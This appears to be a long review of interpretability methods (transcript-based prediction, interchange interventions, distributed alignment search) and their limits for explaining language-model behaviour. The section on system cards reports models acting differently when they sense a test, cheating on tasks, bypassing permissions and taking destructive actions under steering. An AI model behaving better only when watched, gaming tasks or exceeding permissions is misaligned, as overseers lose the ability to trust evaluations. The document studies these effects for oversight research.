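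These tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers secretly train a model to have a quirk and an investigator tries to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a trained-in quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If a model has a secret word, for example, the tool may report that word even though nobody has mentioned it. In the randomNum case, the cause is two ordinary words in the prompt, "min" and "max", so the investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports them.

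The tools might still suggest explanations that an investigator wouldn't think of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

The null result covers only tools that read activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods such as *steering* and *activation patching*, which change activations and observe the effect, because they could approximate the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. The exclusion was reasonable for a prediction test, but it left untested the methods best suited to finding causes inside a network.

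It is also weak evidence about agents. Only about 9% of the prompts in the main source were agentic, meaning they involved tools or system prompts, and no response could exceed 500 tokens. The experiments didn't test whether the tools under study help explain an agent's decision after hundreds of steps.

Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviors were fairly simple, and that states such as an intention to conceal something may be easier to detect in activations. Anthropic uses tools like these in its published safety evaluations to support, for example, the statement that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That statement is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them unless it saw doing so as legitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on tool outputs.

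### Training a model to predict its own changes

If models are poor at predicting their own behavior, training might help. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change the behavior, and trained it to give the answer they had measured. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Opus ran the investigations for the smaller model, but the larger model investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement couldn't have come from a more capable investigator.

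They then tested the models on a task that wasn't part of the training. Some prompts included the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and others included a cue to the answer of an exam question. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the opinion or the cue. Half of the cases were true and half false, so guessing gives 50%. The accuracies below follow from the published error rates:

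| Predictor | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 87% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3-8B | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 65% | 80% |

Training helped in all four comparisons, but a trained model beat Opus, which read the same transcript, in only one. The larger model's accuracy was low partly because it rarely predicted that its answer would change. Even after training, it predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where removing the user's opinion would have changed its answer.

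Both models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. There they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

A yes/no answer about a proposed edit is of limited use, because anyone could run the edit instead. Naming a cause that nobody had thought to test would be more useful, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write the investigators' explanations. In the tests with opinions and cues, the larger model's accuracy at identifying when these had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve. It cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

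Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models and measured whether they helped to predict the effects of edits on new investigations. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The team contrasts this with a more positive result from another group, which studied how models explain classifications of data in tables.

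### Does a model know itself best?

A model that predicts its own behavior might have information about itself that outsiders lack, which researchers call *privileged access*. Or it might have learned from the training data how models like it tend to behave. To tell these apart, researchers train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behavior better than the second model can.

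Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23,944 examples for each. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself.

However, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested versions of the same two models and found that Qwen predicted its own behavior better than Llama did. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained each model to predict how Qwen's answer would change if the hint were removed. Qwen predicted the result exactly in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen did so in only 8.9%.

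Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder and coauthors' earlier study of hints found no advantage with other models. They also suggest that a varied set of behaviors may need more training data before privileged access can emerge.

The multiple-choice task may also offer a shortcut. Suppose the hint is "B" and Qwen answers B. A lightly retrained copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would have answered without the hint by answering the question itself. If it gets C, the hint probably mattered. Llama would have to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy would have an advantage because it can redo the task, which doesn't require any record of what caused the first answer. The shortcut would help much less with CHIVE's claims, which concern how often something happens across many long responses.

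One way to check would be to look only at questions that Qwen and Llama answer identically without a hint. If Qwen's advantage disappeared on those questions, the shortcut would probably explain it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, cites another negative result. Models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, no more accurately than that of other models.

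### Graphs of a model's concepts

CHIVE explains one behavior at a time. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to draw a single causal graph of how a model handles a whole task, such as diagnosing an illness from a patient's description. Their method has four phases.

1. The model classifies a set of texts. Its own answers, right or wrong, become the outcome to explain.
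2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and records which diagnoses each concept supports in each text.
3. The model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. For example, it might remove the detail that a headache gets worse in bright light. The method keeps a rewrite if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did, then edits the new text in turn. This builds up chains of edited texts that cover unusual combinations of concepts.
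4. An algorithm for inferring causes from data draws arrows among the concepts and from the concepts to the answer.

Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test whether the answer's *parents*, the concepts with arrows into it, predict it better than other sets of concepts do. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the parents, then the average accuracy for sets that leave out at least one parent.

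| Model | Diagnosis | Movie review sentiment | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The parents did 2 to 8 points better in every cell. On the diagnosis task, which used artificial patient descriptions, the models also found the symptoms from which the data was generated. On real movie reviews, different models produced different concepts, which might matter to someone choosing between the models.

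Still, these results are only modest evidence that the arrows are causal. The average alternative is a weak baseline because it includes sets with very little information. The concepts are also not independent of the answer, because their values record which diagnoses the model labels them as supporting. If a model labels light sensitivity as evidence of migraine, it's not surprising that the label helps predict a migraine diagnosis.

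Predictive accuracy is evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The rewritten texts would allow a test of the next rung, intervention. If light sensitivity is a causal parent of the diagnosis and fatigue isn't, rewriting light sensitivity should change the diagnosis more often than rewriting fatigue, as long as the other concepts stay fixed. An outside check that each edit changed only one concept would also help, because the same model proposes the concepts, labels them and writes the edits.

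The method also assumes that the text affects the answer only through the listed concepts. If the model responds to something else, such as the length of the description, the graph can't represent that effect.

### Prediction without explanation

Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on Gemma fairly well just by reading transcripts, and the trained Qwen models did so with a single yes or no answer. None of them gave an explanation with these predictions. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model has identified the cause, and an explanation should get credit only for how much it improves the predictions.

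A failed prediction is easier to interpret. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. If popularity were the main cause, the order of the list shouldn't matter much. But when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

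A successful prediction is strong evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would have predicted something else. Gemma might get the range of `randomNum` wrong because the parameter names `min` and `max` suggest the ends of a range. Or it might be recalling a very common piece of code that uses the same names but multiplies by `max - min`. Its answer would be correct for that code. Both explanations predict that renaming the parameters `a` and `b` will fix the error. Their predictions differ more for `upper` and `lower`, which also suggest a range but are less typical of that code. The error rate with those names was 57%, which favors the first explanation, but the drop from 87% means the second could also be partly right.

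As with an agent's perceived risk, other rival explanations may predict the same behavior for every possible prompt. For example, Gemma traced each step of the function correctly but then gave the wrong range. It may have computed the right range internally and then overridden it, or it may never have combined the steps. Distinguishing these explanations may require experiments on the network's activations.

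## How is a simplified model checked against the network's internal computation?

Prompts alone may not distinguish the two explanations of Gemma's mistake with `randomNum`, because two different computations can give the same answer to every input.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a small logic task to illustrate this. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to combine three true-or-false statements. It could do this in two ways, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

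$$(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3 \qquad \text{or} \qquad (o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$$

The formulas give the same output for all eight combinations of inputs, but only the one on the left computes whether $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true.

The difference matters when part of the computation fails. Suppose $o_2$ and $o_3$ are true, $o_1$ is false, and an unfamiliar wording makes the network lose the value of $o_3$ at one point in the computation. A network that uses the formula on the left will answer incorrectly, but one that uses the formula on the right may still be correct, depending on which bracket the error affects.

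An investigator who can edit only an agent's prompt can't set its perceived risk separately. Access to the activations makes this possible, but the investigator first has to find where the network represents perceived risk.

### Swapping part of one run into another

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the values they take on another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. It has two hidden units:

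$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The high-level model stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, and outputs $V_1 \wedge V_2$.

Suppose an investigator guesses that $h_1$ plays the role of $V_1$. One test of the guess goes as follows.

1. Run the network on a *base input*, here (false, true). The hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is false.
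2. Run it on a *source input*, here (true, true). The hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is true.
3. Run the base input again, but replace $h_1$ with its value from the source. The hidden units are now 0.60 and 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the answer is false.
4. Make the matching change in the high-level model. $V_1$ takes the value "true" from the source and $V_2$ keeps the value "true" from the base, so the answer is true.

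The answers differ, so the guess fails on this pair.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. Four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs make 16 swaps. The network's output matches the prediction on 15 of them, an accuracy of 94%. Even a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the high-level model predicts "true" for only four of the swaps.

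*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the high-level model.

### Learning where to look

The guess failed because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of hidden values by 20 degrees separates them again:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2 = x_2$$

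If we swap $y_1$ instead of $h_1$ and then undo the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true" as predicted. All 16 swaps now match the high-level model's predictions. The high-level model was right about this network, but the investigator had been testing individual units, and the variable was encoded in a combination of them.

Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns the right rotation from examples, because nobody could find it by eye in a layer with thousands of units.

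1. The investigator chooses a layer, a high-level variable and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. An orthogonal matrix $R$, which preserves lengths and angles and can be undone exactly, re-expresses the activations $h$ as $z = Rh$. This is the alignment map. The first $k$ coordinates of $z$ stand for the variable. The others hold everything else, including activity that, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes, may have no effect on the task.
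3. For many pairs of inputs, the method replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, undoes the rotation and lets the network finish its computation.
4. It compares each resulting output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts $R$ to reduce the total error:

$$L(R) = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{loss}\big(\text{network's output after the swap},\ \text{high-level model's output after the swap}\big)$$

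5. The investigator measures the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

Only $R$ changes during training, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn $k$ as well and applied it to Alpaca, an early chatbot model.

The held-out test in the last step matters because a flexible search can overfit the pairs it trains on. Geiger and colleagues computed their scores on the training pairs, so those scores may be somewhat too high.

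Their main experiment used the same task as the XNOR circuit, deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, but with networks that had learned it from examples. They compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly and fit the network's answers equally well, so only the swaps could distinguish them. In the first layer of a network with 16 hidden units, the model that computes whether each pair matches reached an accuracy of 100%. A model that computes this only for the left pair reached 90%, and one that only stores the first object reached 52%, which is close to chance. Without a rotation, a search over groups of individual neurons found a match of at most 60% for any of the three models.

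A second experiment shows that a variable can pass this test and still have a misleading name. BERT, an early language model, was used to classify whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other perfectly matched a subspace of layer 9. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside that subspace, they could swap the identity of a single word with 98% accuracy. The network apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search on the network that compared pairs of objects did no better than chance, which suggests that this network stored the relation.

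(They also applied the method to untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, which is one reason to be careful with high scores.)

### Who thinks the cup holds beer?

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to study how a language model tracks what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model should answer coffee.

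The high-level model has two lookups, called *lookbacks*. The language model first numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. When the question arrives, it uses the character and the container to find the drink's number, here "second drink". It then uses that number to retrieve the word "coffee" from the story. So just before it answers, its activations should hold a pointer to the second drink and, a few layers later, the word itself.

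To test this, they wrote a source story in which Carla acts first and fills her container with tea, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink in that story. They then copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the source story into the original one. If those activations hold the word "tea", the answer should change from coffee to tea. If they hold a pointer to the first drink, it should change to beer, because beer is the first drink in the original story.

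When Prakash and colleagues swapped activations in layers 34 to 52, Llama-3-70B consistently switched its answer to beer. Beer is the right answer to neither of the two stories, so it would be hard to explain as an answer carried over from one of them. With swaps from layer 56 on, the model switched to tea in all 80 test cases.

Other stories mention that one character can see the other. For these, the high-level model predicts a third lookup, which matches a marker in the visibility sentence with a copy of it at the question. Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character could not see the other's actions, so the correct answer was "unknown", and swapped in activations from stories in which the character could. Swapping activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the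 layers between, neither swap worked alone, but doing both did. We would expect this if the lookup happens in those layers and fails when only one of the two markers changes.

The study used short stories with two characters, and only questions that the model already answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues can't tell exactly what information the visibility lookup retrieves. The study also looked at the beliefs of fictional characters. An agent that deletes a folder because it assumes the files are scratch work may or may not store that assumption in a similar way.

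### From two drinks to twenty

A pointer to "the second drink" works well when there are two drinks. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether language models still rely on position when the list is longer. They designed pairs of inputs for which three possible mechanisms give three different answers. Here is one pair in shortened form:

- *Base:* Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
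- *Source:* Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They ran the model on the base and replaced the activations at its last token with those from the source.

| What the activations carry over | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the person asked about (second) | jam |
| The name of the person asked about (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
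| Nothing relevant | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were groups near the right position, as if position gave the model only a rough location. The name and the direct pointer helped it find the exact group.

A pointer to the answer is useful because a language model can only look back at earlier text. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't have stored "tea" with Tim's name, because it read the name first. To check that the swap carried a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the base. The model didn't answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when they made the swap one layer later, which suggests that it had turned the pointer into a word by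 then.

They then built a high-level model that combines all three mechanisms. It gives each group $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, N(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$, and it is wider for positions in the middle. The other terms add a fixed amount to the group with the matching name, $i_L$, and the group with the matching answer, $i_R$. (Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights also depend on where in the list the group is.)

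Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the combined model's weights on 70% of their data and tested them on held-out data. The model's predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Each test case was an average over 150 swaps, so the 0.95 measures how well the model predicts average behaviour, not the result of a single swap.

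Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the name mechanism weakened and position became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. This could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs. An agent's history of earlier steps is usually a long input.

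### What to do with a score of 78%

The position model for lists is partly right. Li and colleagues developed a four-step method to find where it is right, which an average accuracy doesn't show.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Find the best match for a high-level variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
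3. Link two inputs if swaps between them match the high-level model's predictions in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

In the logic task, the first high-level model was deliberately too simple, with a single variable for the final answer. It partially matched the network at an early point, with an accuracy of about 78%. In the largest group of linked inputs, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, so the final answer was just $o_3$. This suggested that the network was storing only $o_3$ at that point.

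A quick calculation supports their diagnosis. Suppose each statement is true half the time and a swap at this point changes only $o_3$. The prediction then fails in two situations:

- $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true in the base and the source's final answer is false, which has a probability of 1/4 × 3/8 = 3/32.
- $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false in the base, while in the source it is true and $o_3$ is false. This has a probability of 3/4 × 1/8, which is also 3/32.

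The expected accuracy is therefore 1 − 6/32, or 81%, close to the measured 78%.

Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a variable and found an almost perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. So the network uses the formula on the left, $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, a conclusion they could not have reached from inputs and outputs alone.

They also applied the method to the position model, using Gemma 2 2B and lists of ten groups. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The method recovered the pattern Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand, separating the first three positions and the last from the middle positions. Accuracy was 90% on the inputs picked out by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on those picked out by one that used features of the network's activations.

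Their third case shows why it matters what a group contains. They tried to isolate where Llama 3.1 8B stores the main language of a city, separately from facts such as its country and continent. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Those high scores mean little, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would also pass. The position result is more convincing because swaps between the first group and the last should change the answer, and they do.

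### Doing without a known algorithm

All of these studies needed an algorithm for the task so that the investigators could calculate the right output for each swap, but nobody can write such an algorithm for most of what agents do.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that distributed alignment search uses only the high-level model's output after a swap, not its inner workings. In their method, the investigator therefore supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

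In one example, the base is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A, and the correct option is the second, C. The source is another question whose fourth option is correct. To find where the network stores the position of the correct option, the investigator tests whether the base takes on the source's position, which would change its answer from C to A. Training pairs are random, and the expected answers come from the network's own probabilities on the source question, whether or not its answer there is correct.

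This method reached 90.8% accuracy for the position of the correct option in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 91.4% for a version trained on carefully designed pairs with known answers. It does less well on some other variables, such as the carried digit in two-digit addition, for which its best layer in the same model reached 46%, compared with 26% for a random subspace.

Training on the network's own answers is particularly useful for explaining mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested this on held-out pairs of school science questions in which Gemma got the source question wrong. After a swap, the base took on Gemma's wrong answer 86% of the time when they had trained on Gemma's own answers, and 72% of the time when they had trained on the correct ones. An investigator usually wants to explain what the network did, including its errors, so training on correct answers can be the wrong choice.

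The variable didn't carry over fully to a new format. The training used letter labels. Swapping activations from a question with digit labels into one with letter labels still changed the answer more than 92% of the time. Swapping from letters into digits had the expected effect less than half the time, although Gemma answered 95% of the questions with digit labels correctly, so it must also have used something else to answer them.

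One could try the same approach on an agent's decision, with a list of answers such as "send the email", "ask the user first" and "do nothing". Muratore and Mathis warn that a clean list may be hard to write for more abstract variables. An agent's choice also takes many tokens and steps, while all of these experiments concern a single short answer.

### Turning down the thought of a test

The closest experiments on agents come from *system cards*, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* from 2025 was the company's first to include tools for examining a model's internals. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how researchers reduced that model's internal signs that it was being tested, which sometimes led to more misaligned responses. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the misalignment rate rose from 0%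 to 8%.

Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers used an automated pipeline to generate pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an agent realises that it is being tested and one in which it doesn't. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction for "test awareness". In the same way, they found directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. They then subtracted a small amount of one direction from the activations while an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. As a control, they subtracted directions derived from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

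This tests a small causal model:

$$\text{scenario} \to \text{internal sign of a test} \to \text{conduct}$$

Changing the middle variable while keeping the scenario fixed improves on sorting runs by what the model wrote, the method used in the blackmail study. If the internal sign has no effect on the model's behavior, subtracting it should change that behavior no more than subtracting an unrelated direction, such as one about trains.

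The change had a moderate effect. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it behaved worse overall, mainly by cooperating more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the change, the model behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without it.

However, this is a much looser check than an interchange intervention. The causal model predicts only that behavior will get worse, not what the agent will do in any particular scenario, so there is no accuracy to report. A small effect could mean that test awareness hardly matters or that the subtraction removed only part of it. It is also unclear whether the direction represents being tested, no real person being at risk, or both.

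The same system card describes an experiment on something closer to caution. According to the summary in *Section 4b*, adding directions for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding directions for frustration, or for a cautious and perfectionist persona, had the opposite effects. The proposed explanation is that mood affects deliberation, which in turn affects destructive action. But adding a direction can change deliberation and action separately. Researchers could test the explanation by holding the amount of deliberation fixed, for instance by giving the agent the same written reasoning each time, and checking whether the effect on its actions disappears.

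More recent system cards seem to focus more on detecting test awareness than on measuring its effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports significant test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts but gives little estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. A transcript counts towards the 43% if a judge model classifies the internal readings as connecting the awareness to a concrete choice. This classification is an interpretation of the readings, and only an intervention could show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

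Prompts can change test awareness too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative because they come from a single environment, and the line might have worked by reminding the model of rules about cheating.

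Someone with access to the model's activations could combine the two approaches. They would find a subspace for test awareness, run the task with and without the extra line, and copy the activations in that subspace from the runs with the line into the runs without it. If test awareness explains the whole effect, this should cut cheating from 34% to about 7%, and copying in the other direction should raise it to about 34%.

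## What can a successful internal check fail to establish?

Suppose an investigator finds a part of an agent's network that seems to hold the agent's perceived risk. Swapping that part between runs changes the agent's decisions exactly as a simple causal model predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Even this score doesn't establish that the agent assesses how risky a situation is and acts on that assessment.

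That conclusion depends on the alignment map, the function that re-expresses the activations before the swap. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without some limit on the map, a perfect score is almost no evidence about how a network works.

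### A map that does the work

The XNOR circuit checks whether each pair of objects matches ($B_1$ and $B_2$) and then compares the two results. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the same answers in a different way. Its variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. This circuit outputs $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on the answer.

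An investigator who thinks $D_1$ plays the role of $B_1$ can test this by swapping $D_1$ between inputs. The swap never changes the answer, although the XNOR circuit predicts a change whenever the first pair matches in one input but not in the other. If half the swaps are between such inputs, the accuracy is 50%.

Now let the map replace $D_2$ with $E$, which is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $D_1 = 1$, $D_2 = 0$ and $E = 0$. The investigator copies $D_1 = 0$ from another input, keeps $E = 0$ and undoes the map. Since $E = 0$ means that $D_1$ and $D_2$ differ, $D_2$ becomes 1 and the answer flips, as the XNOR circuit predicts. The circuit also predicts the result of every other swap. The accuracy is now 100%, but only because undoing the map changes $D_2$.

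### Any algorithm, any network

The theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved extends this trick to almost any network. If the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including swaps of several variables at once, and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
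2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

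The second assumption may look demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet it with probability one when their weights are random. (The proof ignores the rounding of numbers in real computers.)

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Different inputs produce different activations, so the map can store in every coordinate a number that identifies the whole input. Any single coordinate is then enough to compute any of the algorithm's variables. Without a swap, undoing the map restores the original activation, and the network answers correctly as usual.

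A swap between two different inputs creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The definition doesn't limit where the map sends such a combination, so the map in the proof sends it to an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The map is therefore in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for each combination to have its own.

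This undermines the main reason for looking inside an agent. Prompts alone can't show whether mentioning patients directly causes an agent to refuse or does so by raising the agent's perceived risk, so investigators turn to the activations. But if the map is unrestricted and the assumptions hold, both explanations get a perfect score.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can learn much more complicated maps.

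They first repeated the experiment on pairs of objects. In the trained networks, the comparison of each pair could be found using rotations in the early layers but not in the third. The more flexible maps reached nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the scores no longer showed where the network made the comparison. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

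They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The high-level algorithm has a single inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

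The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the largest model's ability at the task, which it began to learn after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible map, by contrast, was nearly perfect from the start. An investigator can check for this problem by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, it reflects the map rather than anything the network has learned. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so part of their score may also have come from the rotations themselves.

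### Does the explanation carry over to new cases?

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the right map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The search failed for the algorithm that only stores the first object, where accuracy stayed near 50% even with the flexible map. Further tests suggested that the network kept the information but that the map was too small to use it.

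In the experiment with names, the maps worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names that never appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test did not detect this problem. A better test changes something that shouldn't matter to the variable, such as the names, the topic or the format.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this idea. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives an investigator control over the output. They compare the theorem to results such as Richens and Everitt's proof that robust agents learn causal models. Both kinds of result show that some structure must exist, but not how the system represents it.

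However, they argue that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. If someone only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, the map would arguably be enough. But people usually want to predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, so they should choose maps that help them do this.

Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, the child should also manage with arrows pointing up and down. There is no reason to expect this if the child relies on a lookup table built from shapes and faces, because the table has no entries for arrows.

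Geiger and colleagues also discuss when a part of a system represents something. The part has to carry information about the thing, the system has to use that information, and the part has to be able to be wrong. Taken alone, $D_1$ in the second circuit fails the second condition, because the circuit never uses it. But they allow that the combined operation on $D_1$ and $D_2$ could represent whether the first pair matches, so these conditions don't rule out the strange map by themselves.

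There is some evidence that internal variables can help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and coauthors, who used linear maps to locate variables, then used those variables to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency. However, the tools that only read activations didn't improve predictions about edited prompts.

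### Rotations can mislead too

One response is to allow only rotations. This has some support, because Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable in a form linear maps can't find. But small recurrent networks do store variables in such forms, so a rotation would miss them.

Rotations can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose the input $x$ is 0 or 1 and a layer has three units:

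- $h_1$ equals $x$, but no later part of the network reads it.
- $h_2$ is 0 on every input.
- $h_3$ equals $x$.

The network outputs 1 if $2h_2 + h_3$ is more than 0.5. On real inputs, only $h_3$ affects the answer.

Suppose an investigator looks for $x$ in the first two units and rotates them by 45 degrees, so that the swap takes their sum from the source and keeps their difference from the base. If the base has $x = 0$ and the source has $x = 1$, the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays 0, so both units become 0.5. The network computes $2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1$ and outputs 1. In the opposite direction, the units become 0.5 and −0.5, the total is $-1 + 1 = 0$, and the network outputs 0. The swap achieves 100% accuracy by activating $h_2$, which is otherwise 0, even though neither unit affects the answer on any real input.

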